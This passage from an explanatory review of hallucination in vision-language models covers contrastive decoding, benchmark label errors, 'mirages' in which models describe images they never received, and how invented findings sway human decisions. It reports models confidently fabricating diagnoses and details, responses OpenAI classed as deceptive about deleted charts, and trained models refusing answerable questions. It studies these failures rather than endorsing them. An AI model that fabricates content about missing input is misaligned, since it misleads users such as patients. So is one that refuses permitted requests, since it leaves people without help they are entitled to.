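| fork | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| cup | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.2 = 4.0 |

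With the real image, the model gives "fork" a probability of 60 per cent. Adding noise to the image hardly changes the score for "fork", which shows that the word depended little on the image, but it greatly lowers the score for "cup". Subtracting the noisy-image scores from the real-image scores reduces the probability of "fork" to 31 per cent, and the model will probably write "cup".

The method assumes that the noise does not weaken the model's tendency to predict the invented object. But if the model predicts a fork that is not there because the image shows a plate, noise that hides the plate also lowers the score for "fork", so the method subtracts less from it. The noisy scores might then be 1.5 for "fork" and 1.6 for "cup". After the subtraction, the new scores are 4.5 and 3.6, and the probability of "fork" rises from 60 to 71 per cent.

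Leng and colleagues added a safeguard that prevents the subtraction from promoting absurd words. The software drops any candidate word whose probability, given the real image, is less than a tenth of the most probable candidate's. This safeguard turned out to be responsible for much of the method's apparent success.

Accuracy on POPE rose for all three models that Leng and colleagues tested, by up to 5.8 points, but their figures show that two of the three wrongly answered yes about absent objects more often. In the co-occurrence setting on MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5's rate of wrong yes answers rose from about 15 to 22 per cent. Its accuracy still rose, from 79.0 to 80.9 per cent, because it also recognised more of the objects that were present. Only InstructBLIP's rate of wrong yes answers fell, from about 27 to 20 per cent.

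Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, explain both effects. A model shown the noisy image mostly answers "no", presumably because it can't recognize anything in it. Contrastive decoding subtracts that output, which pushes the final answer toward "yes". This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent on a set of questions where the model had been answering "no" too often, and lowered it from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent on a set where it hadn't. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

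The safeguard accounts for the rest. Leng and colleagues had the software choose each answer at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. In one example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 assigned 91.2 per cent to "no", the right answer, and 8.8 per cent to "yes", so a random choice would be wrong about one time in eleven. The safeguard eliminates "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model is always right in this case. Always choosing the most probable answer, called greedy decoding, would have had the same effect.

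Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found the same in free descriptions. The table gives per-sentence CHAIR percentages for 500 images.

| How the software picks words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrastive decoding with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
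| Random drawing with the safeguard only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Replacing the subtraction with random numbers of about the same size improved LLaVA-1.5's score from 57.2 to 51.4 per cent (lower is better). On 257 POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly said yes, the subtraction pushed 96.5 per cent of the answers further toward "yes".

Expectation may still play a part in inventions, but the subtraction fails to isolate it. Bendre and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the object in the question was present, and these worked fairly well even when the model was given the noisy image. Much of the evidence about the object is therefore in both runs and cancels out. The same probes could recover the right answer from LLaVA-1.5's eighth layer, and the wrong "yes" formed by the twelfth, so the model had the information but did not use it,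 as with many misreadings.

Later versions distort the image more selectively. For instance, *Mask What Matters* (2026) aligns the distortion with the objects in the image. Any such method must outperform greedy decoding before its gains can count as evidence about why models add things that are not in the image.

### Whether the older tests still separate models

The differences between good models on POPE are now smaller than the errors in the test. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check the labels of all 500 of its MSCOCO images. The official answer was wrong for 9.3 per cent of the "yes" questions and debatable for 13.8 per cent. In one case, parsley on a plate had been labelled as broccoli. The official answer was wrong for 1.7 per cent of the "no" questions, often because the annotators had missed something small such as a person behind glass, and debatable for 4.3 per cent.

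Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models, whose average F1 scores on the original labels were between 85.7 and 90.1 per cent. Correcting the labels and dropping the debatable questions moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to second. In the random setting, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the old labels had counted many of them as correct. The corrected scores ran from 88.2 to 94.2 per cent, so even an accurate version of the test leaves little room for higher scores. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests.

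Newer models still score better on CHAIR. With greedy decoding, in the table above, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023 mentioned at least one object that was not in the image in half of its detailed descriptions, while the two models from 2025 did so in 23 and 29 per cent. Their per-instance scores were also lower, at 7.3 and 8.1 per cent against 13.9, so shorter captions don't fully explain the improvement. More cautious descriptions may still explain part of it, because the comparison does not include recall, the share of objects in the image that a model mentions.

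Many researchers still test repairs on old models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), from November, reports a new method's results on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both released in 2023. The method lowers CHAIR per instance to 10.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2 per cent for InstructBLIP, and raises average F1 on POPE to 87.7 and 85.6 respectively. The LLaVA-1.5 CHAIR result is better than the 13.9 per cent that Bendre and colleagues got with greedy decoding, although the set-ups may differ. But Qwen2.5-VL has a lower rate with no repair at all, and newer models may no longer make the errors that a method corrects in a 2023 model.

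Current models differ much more on questions with false premises than on questions about objects that are in the image. The ten models tested on PVFH-Bench scored 94 to 99 per cent when the question was about an object that was there, and 2 to 75 per cent when it presupposed a look-alike that wasn't. Qwen3.5-Plus scored highest on the look-alike questions, but it had also selected the pairs of objects, and a related model, Qwen3.5-Flash, graded the answers. When a look-alike replaced an ordinary absent object, scores fell by 29 points under Qwen3.5-Flash and 28 under a second, independent grader, so the choice of grader probably matters little. The benchmark includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so its results can't be carried over to them.

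## Answers about images that were never supplied

Suppose the photograph of the kitchen table fails to upload, and the model receives only the question "What is on the table?" The model should say that no photograph has arrived, but many models describe a table instead. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes an input it never received and gives no sign that anything is missing.

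An image can go missing because the user forgets to attach it, the upload fails, or one program in a chain drops it before passing the request to the next. Hetzscholdt's essay *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, which names Anthropic's model Claude as its writer, adds scanned documents with no readable text and links that lead to a login page.

### Questions about nothing

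To measure how often models produce mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, which include chest X-rays, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question without an image and without further instructions. Where a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty:

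mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that do either

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the non-existent images more than 60 per cent of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number plate as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. When asked to identify an object in the sky, it described the polar ice cap of Mars, while GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the dark plains of the Moon. GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report, with separate findings and a conclusion that nothing acute was wrong.

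People who use these models through the companies' own apps probably see fewer mirages. Asadi and colleagues ran their main tests through the interfaces that software developers use, and found that the apps acknowledged a missing image more often. When they added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt, the apps' mirage rates rose to similar levels. That line is false, so a model that accepts it is partly following the user. A program that records an attachment and then loses it could accidentally create the same situation.

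### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their account, a hallucinating model fills in unsupported details "within a valid epistemic frame", such as describing a fork that isn't in a photograph of a table. In a mirage the frame itself is false, because there is no photograph. They note that a mirage can still lead to a correct answer. If a model reports pneumonia on an X-ray that failed to upload, the patient may well have pneumonia.

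If a hallucination is a report of content that the input does not contain, a mirage is the extreme case, because the input consists only of the question and every visual detail in the answer is invented. A diagnosis that happens to be correct is still a hallucination, just as it would be a hallucination for a model to report a dog that was really there but standing behind the photographer. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, so their definition would not cover the correct diagnosis, though it would still cover the claim that the X-ray shows it.

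A false frame is also hard to distinguish from a valid one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use "mirage" for answers about blank and wrong images as well as missing ones. If a user asks about a magazine and the photograph shows a different room, an answer about the magazine is a mirage in their sense. If the photograph shows the right room but no magazine, the question contains the kind of false premise that PVFH-Bench tests. The model has no evidence of a magazine in either case.

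The separate name is still useful because fixing one problem may not fix the other. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on LRV-Instruction, a dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about a real image. After this training, the model produced mirages for 74 per cent of blank and wrong images, up from 45 per cent. When they taught a model to decline questions about blank and wrong images, its accuracy on HallusionBench rose only from 56.2 to 56.7 per cent.

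### Invented diagnoses

When the missing image is a medical one, the invented findings may lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, then asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They presented the image as the user's own chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide or skin mole, and repeated each prompt 200 times. Taken together, diagnoses of disease clearly outnumbered both "normal" answers and responses that gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common results. The diseases included urgent ones such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

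This is evidence about one model and one prompt. People who ask for a diagnosis of a mole usually have a reason to worry, so the request is itself some evidence of disease. To establish a bias, the researchers would need to know how often real images sent with such a request show disease. If most of them do, Gemini's answers may have matched the usual proportion. GPT-5 wrote its normal chest X-ray report in response to a more neutral request, to interpret the X-ray and say whether anything was abnormal. Even if there is no bias, a patient whose upload fails can still receive a diagnosis of melanoma that is based on no image.

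### Correct answers without the image

A model can score well on a test of vision by way of mirages, because the question and the answer options often give a good deal away. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects, with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 47.9 per cent of them (829) correctly without the images and 76.0 per cent with them. Its mirage score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is 0.63. The four models tested averaged between 0.7 and 0.8 across six benchmarks, and mirage scores were highest on the medical benchmarks.

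The score is misleading in one respect, because a model can get it by guessing. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, tossing a coin gives 50 per cent. If a model got 75 per cent with the images, the coin would have a mirage score of 0.67 without conveying anything about the questions. A fairer ratio subtracts the accuracy expected from chance:

adjusted score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

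The table applies both formulas to GPT-5.1. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical exam questions and MicroVQA questions about microscope images.

| Benchmark | Chance, % | Without images, % | With images, % | Mirage score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MicroVQA | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

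Without images, GPT-5.1 still keeps about half of its above-chance accuracy, so guessing explains only part of the result. Some questions can be answered from their text alone, and some have implausible options that can be ruled out. The questions may also have been in the training data, since most benchmarks are public. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about how that benchmark's questions work.

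A model with a high mirage score may still use images when it has them, just as a student who could guess half the answers in an anatomy exam from the wording might still look closely at every diagram.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table, even though the model had the same information either way. On MMMU-Pro it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told the image is missing, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if the image were there.

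That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the experiment, which covered a single model. The added instruction also asked for reasons and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the provided image. Either could have changed how the model worked. People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it, and the result means this check will miss some of them.

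Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model, which cannot process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that included visual findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

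The small model had learned which options tend to be right in ReXVQA, given how the questions are worded, rather than how to read X-rays. It outscored radiologists who had no comparable practice with 100,000 of the questions, which shows a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the radiologists. A good score and a fluent description of the lungs are therefore poor evidence that a model has used the X-ray.

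### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for cleaning existing benchmarks. They first run every model being compared without the images and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. Then they test all the models, with images, on the remaining questions. When they compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark in the table. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 76.0 to 67.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5 to 41.1 on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5 to 15.4 on MicroVQA.

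These falls partly reflect how B-Clean selects questions, so they don't measure the share of the original scores that models got without using the images. B-Clean removes lucky guesses as well as questions that give the answer away. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. B-Clean would remove all of those, although nothing was wrong with them. It also keeps the questions that every model got wrong, so difficult questions and questions with a wrong answer key make up a larger share of what is left.

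The MicroVQA result shows how strong this selection can be. An accuracy of 15.4 per cent is 37 of the 240 remaining questions, while random guessing would get about 48. A model can score below chance if, when the image doesn't help, it often enough repeats the answer it gave without the image. Those repeated answers must be wrong, because B-Clean kept only questions on which the answer without the image was wrong. Poor image perception alone wouldn't put a model below chance. The shortfall of 11 questions is small enough that bad luck may also have contributed.

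On MMMU-Pro, the same procedure produces good evidence that models use images. GPT-5.1 answered 67.1 per cent of the 428 remaining questions correctly with the images, after answering none correctly without them. Guessing again would have given about 25 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.2 per cent, almost the same as its score on the full benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. They take this as a sign that blind answers had inflated the original ranking. On both benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places behind Gemini 3 Pro. Their new scores differ by only five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so the swaps may be due to chance. The researchers caution that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

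### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. For an answer A to a question Q about an image V, the lowest average penalty that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can at best reach H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. Ignoring the image therefore costs

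H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is what the image adds to the information about the answer that the question already contains.

Ignoring the image may add only a little to a model's training loss. Suppose a training set often asks "Is there a fork on the table?" and the answer is yes for 90 per cent of the photographs. A model that always saw correctly whether there was a fork could answer with no loss. A model that never used the photograph could give "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time, and its loss would average 0.47 bits per question. That average would be 1 bit if half the answers were yes, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent were, and training would then do very little to make the model look for the fork.

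Such small losses in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes need the image. Ahmed and colleagues used ten kinds of material, including X-rays, documents and video frames. Having the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for one kind and by 77 for another. Models must have learned to use images where the gain was so large, yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for all ten kinds.

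The second part of the explanation covers these cases. Training examples nearly always come with the right image, so the training penalty does not depend on what the model would do with no image or a wrong one. Nothing corrects it for answering, and nothing rewards it for declining. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

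p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of image v given question q, based on the training data, and v* is the most likely image. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers as though it had received an image of that kind. Someone who asks which way the fork is pointing would get an answer based on a typical place setting. The same idea could explain the invented diseases, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something notable.

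The averaging is an assumption about what models do. It does not follow from the training penalty, and it is difficult to test by looking at answers. If p̂ matches the training data, then averaging over all the images gives p(a | q), the prediction from the question alone. A model that filled in a typical place setting could therefore give the same answers as one that had only learned which words usually follow such a question.

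### Two possible mechanisms

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for such a difference. They propose that mirages arise in two ways. With "spurious images", the model builds internal vectors that represent visual content it never received, and answers from those. With "textual biases", it answers from the wording of the question, with no visual content involved.

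They looked for the two mechanisms in models' answers with the image present, reasoning that a model can ignore an image it has. They put each question to two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, once with the image and once without. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the first response mirage-like. If, without the image, the model responded that it couldn't answer, they labelled the first response normal. They then trained probes on the models' internal vectors to distinguish the two groups. To keep the probes from relying on the subject of a question, they reworded each question several times and paired mirage-like and normal responses to the same question.

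On VQA-RAD, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the simplest probes were right 75 per cent of the time for Ovis and 72 per cent for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 62 and 59 per cent of the time. The probes did worse on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, at between 57 and 68 per cent, and in some cases were barely more accurate than the word-based classifier.

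Ben-Levi and colleagues think the probes did worse there because those benchmarks mix the two mechanisms, which a single probe can't easily separate from normal answers. VQA-RAD questions are short and contain few clues, so a model would have to rely on spurious images. To support this, they measured how much the text of a question raises a model's probability for the correct answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

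For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the text helped. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so on average the questions made the model less likely to give the correct answer.

This evidence is indirect, because probes can fail on a benchmark for many reasons besides a mixture of mechanisms. A more direct test didn't support the idea. The researchers trained separate probes on questions a person could answer from the text and questions a person would need the image for. If each group mostly involved one mechanism, the probes should have improved, but their accuracy stayed around 60 per cent.

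Another kind of probe reached 96 to 97 per cent on VQA-RAD by comparing a model's vectors with and without the image. The researchers had chosen the mirage-like responses for being nearly the same with and without the image. Similar responses tend to produce similar vectors, so this selection may explain much of the probe's success. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as "an empirically motivated hypothesis, not a causal claim", which seems right. To test a causal claim, someone would have to alter the supposed spurious image inside a model and see whether the answer changed.

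### Rewards for answering

Developers could correct mirages in the later stages of training, when they score a model's complete responses, but the scoring often encourages them. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so even an unlikely guess is worth making. If a wrong answer cost c points, a guess with probability p of being right would pay only when

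p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If each wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50 per cent. Without the images, GPT-5.1 got 829 MMMU-Pro questions right and at most 901 wrong, which gives it 48 points out of 100 under ordinary scoring. If it answered every question, the one-point penalty would reduce its score to −4, slightly below the 0 it would have scored by requesting the images instead.

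OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions without images. The older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

OpenAI also tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, after deleting all the charts. It classed 87 per cent of o3's responses as deceptive (Hetzscholdt gives 86.7), compared with 9 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The test closely resembles that training, so GPT-5's rate may be higher for other kinds of missing input.

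The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about a deleted chart 34 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 54 per cent of the time for most prompts and 89 per cent when the prompt set strict requirements for the answer's form, such as "Only output an integer". The later tests counted attempts to answer rather than deceptive responses, which may partly explain the rise from 9 to 34 per cent but not the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

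OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to those strict requirements. A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to say that the chart is missing. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose mirage rate rose from 45 to 90 per cent when they instructed it to answer directly. But strict formats can't explain all of GPT-5.2's problem, since it also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was flexible.

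More recent models have improved on related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given tasks that needed a search tool, but the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8 per cent of cases, compared with 80.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. These prompts differ from those in Phantom-0, so the figures can't be compared directly with its 60 per cent.

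### Training models to decline

If models produce mirages because training never includes a missing image, the obvious remedy is to include some. Ahmed and colleagues did this with a method they call TIDE, which has two stages. The first trains the projector to match each question with its own image rather than with others. The second trains a small set of added weights in the language model, using each question four times:

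- with the right image, where the target is the answer
- with a blank image, where the target is a statement that the image is blank
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, where the target is to decline
- with an unrelated image, where the target is also to decline.

The researchers trained ten open models on 3,000 questions and tested them on 1,000 others. They trained some models more than once with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the responses using captions of the images the models had actually received. It didn't count a response as a mirage if the tested model flagged the problem or correctly described the wrong image. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of the blank and wrong images. After training, the rates were 2.9 to 18.1 per cent.

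The true rates are probably lower both before and after training, because people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60 per cent of the judge's mirage verdicts. The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where one model's rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 per cent.

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, using only the second stage of training, to find out which part mattered. False abstention is the share of questions that the model declined to answer even though it had the right image.

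| Training examples | Mirages, blank image, % | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind, % | Mirages, unrelated image, % | False abstention, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

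The second row is good evidence for Ahmed and colleagues' explanation. Training the model on questions with their correct images, as developers usually do, made mirages almost universal. When blank images were added to the training, the model declined to answer every time the image was blank but still answered when given the wrong image, so practice at refusing unanswerable questions did not make it check the image.

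The paper's theorem contributes much less to the result. It concerns a contrast between images, based on how much each one raises the probability of the right answer:

advantage of image v = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, no image)

A model that ignores images gives every candidate the same advantage, so it can do no better than chance at picking out the right one. Ahmed and colleagues prove that such a model cannot be optimal once this contrast is part of the training penalty. The proof does not cover the first stage of TIDE, which trained a different contrast that compares question and image vectors without using the answers. When they trained the theorem's contrast in a side experiment, mirages stayed near their original level. The "no image" term is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so this training does not affect what the model does without an image.

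The first stage also does not seem to help much in practice. By itself, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 per cent. The second stage alone lowered the rate to between 4 and 13 per cent in development tests with three seeds, about as low as the full method did.

Reducing mirages also makes models decline questions they could have answered. In four runs of the full method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, false abstention rates ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent and were highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of the 15 trained runs, 2.9 per cent, but when questions came with the right image, it declined 44.3 per cent of them and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent.

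Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests arrive with a blank or wrong image, in the same proportions as in the tests. Based on the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original model would produce four or five mirages and decline about 26 of the 990 good requests. After training, it would produce about one mirage and decline about 147 good requests. The training would therefore add more than 30 unnecessary refusals for each mirage it prevented. A hospital might accept that if a refusal only means sending the image again, but most people would find such an assistant very annoying.

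Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and false abstention without retraining. Ahmed and colleagues made the model less likely to begin a refusal, which in one run cut false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent but raised mirages from 6.0 to 10.3 per cent. They also tried leaving the original model unchanged and adding a separate program that rejects images that don't match the question. The best such program caught about as many mirages as the trained model, at a similar rate of false abstention, but the trained model answered more valid questions correctly, 45 per cent against 38. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0 per cent but raised false abstention to 38.0 per cent.

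Much of this can be avoided when the image is missing or blank, because ordinary software can check for both. Wrong images of the right kind are harder to catch. After the full training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still produced mirages for 24 per cent of them on average, compared with 0.4 per cent for blank images. If a request for one patient's X-ray returns another's, neither the software nor the model has any sign of the error unless the question mentions something that the wrong X-ray visibly lacks.

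Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answer with the one it gives when the image is withheld. If the two are alike, the image may have made no difference. They report that a system for heart images built on this principle, with some further checks, produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The comparison requires extra runs for each question and can raise false alarms, since a model may answer that the lungs are clear both when it is given a normal X-ray and when it is given no image.

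## How a false report enters a person's decision

When a model describes an X-ray that failed to upload, the description does no harm until someone acts on it. That person first reads the report, decides whether to check it, and combines it with what else they know. Researchers who study these steps distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the system will be right or serve their purpose, while reliance is what the person does with its output. Overreliance means acting on the output when it is wrong. Someone can distrust a model and still rely on it because checking would take too long.

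### Why an invented detail is hard to catch

If the fork in the description "a plate, a knife, a fork and a green cup" is invented, nothing in the wording reveals it. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to give invented words lower probabilities than correct ones, but an app normally shows only the words. Invented objects also usually fit the scene, so a reader who asks whether the description makes sense will conclude that it does. An invented surfboard would probably make them suspicious.

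The reader therefore has to go back to the original input, which takes a moment for a photograph but an hour for an hour-long recording. Someone who has only the text can't do this.

People are fairly good at spotting errors in a description of something they have just seen. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 people saw a photograph for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time. Each person judged 120 sentences written by a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, half of which contained an error. They were right 84 per cent of the time. They caught 89 per cent of errors about objects, 86 per cent about attributes and 91 per cent about relations, but the differences were not statistically significant. These figures imply that they also rejected about a fifth of the correct sentences.

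Participants missed about one wrong object in nine, even though the researchers had picked sentences with clear errors and the participants knew they would have to judge each sentence. Electrodes on their scalps recorded a stronger response to wrong words they later caught than to correct words or wrong words they missed, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared. The missed errors apparently drew little extra attention, although the recordings can't show whether that was why people missed them.

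### What a positive report is worth

A reader who can't check a report has to judge how likely it is to be true. Suppose a certain finding is present in 5 per cent of images. A model reports it in 90 per cent of the images that have it, and also in 4 per cent of those that don't. In 1,000 images:

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 45 | 38 | 83 |
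| Model does not report it | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 83 positive reports, 45 are true, or about 54 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(present | reported) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.083 ≈ 0.54

The model is right about 957 of the 1,000 images, but only slightly more than half of its positive reports are true. Images without the finding are so common that a 4 per cent error rate on them produces nearly as many false reports as true ones. The share of positive reports that are true would fall below one in five if the finding were present in only 1 per cent of images, and rise to 85 per cent if it were present in 20 per cent.

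The model makes 38 inventions and only five omissions, but an omission may do much more harm. The omissions do more harm in total if each is more than 7.6 times as harmful as an invention. That is likely if an invention leads only to a second look at the image and an omission leaves a cancer untreated. It is less likely if surgeons operate based on the report.

Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a more cautious version of the model reports 80 per cent of real findings and invents the finding in 1 per cent of the other images. Per 1,000 images, it would invent 9.5 findings instead of 38 but miss ten instead of five. About 81 per cent of its positive reports would be true. The cautious version is better unless missing a finding does more than 5.7 times as much harm as inventing one.

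Omissions are also much harder to find than inventions, because they leave no definite claim in the text for the reader to check. A person who looked again at all 83 images with a positive report would find the 38 inventions, about one for every two images. To find the five omissions, the same person would have to look at the other 917 images, about 183 for each omission.

Readers usually have other evidence as well, which is easiest to combine with the report using odds. Before the report, the odds of the finding are 1 to 19. A positive report multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.04, or 22.5, which makes them 22.5 to 19. If a patient's symptoms had already raised the odds to 1 to 4, the same report would raise them to 22.5 to 4, a probability of 85 per cent.

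Combining a model's report with other evidence works only if the report adds something to that evidence. Suppose a doctor mentions a patient's cough in the prompt, and the model's language prior links coughs with pneumonia. The model may then report pneumonia whatever the X-ray shows. If the doctor treats the cough and the report as separate reasons to suspect pneumonia, the doctor counts the cough twice. Similarly, someone who expects a fork on a laid table may take the model's report of one as confirmation, even though the model reported it only because laid tables usually have forks.

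### Invented claims in people's reasoning

Few experiments have tested how invented content affects decisions. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, meaning the researchers recorded their plans beforehand. Participants reviewed standardised information, received an AI reply and chose a medication. The replies contained false claims of varying severity.

In the first study, of 295 people, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a relationship involving risk. They also changed the weight participants gave to how soon a medicine starts to work and how long its effect lasts. Participants were more likely to confuse what the AI had told them with what they had read elsewhere, particularly when the AI made up a causal mechanism. An invented mechanism may be especially easy to absorb because it appears to explain the other facts.

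In the second study, 242 people talked through their decisions. Those who received stronger hallucinations used more of the AI's material in their reasoning, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original evidence. When they later recalled the conversation, they reasoned less well about where a claim had come from. The effects on what they later passed on and on their later reflections were more limited.

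The invented claims influenced these participants' reasoning even though they had seen the original information, which put them in a better position than someone who receives only a model's description. Once someone has forgotten that a claim came from the AI, they have less reason to check it. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) point out that people may still remember the kind of source, such as a chatbot or an encyclopedia, after they have forgotten which one it was. This may depend on whether they noticed the kind of source when they read the claim.

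### Answers about videos that people could have watched

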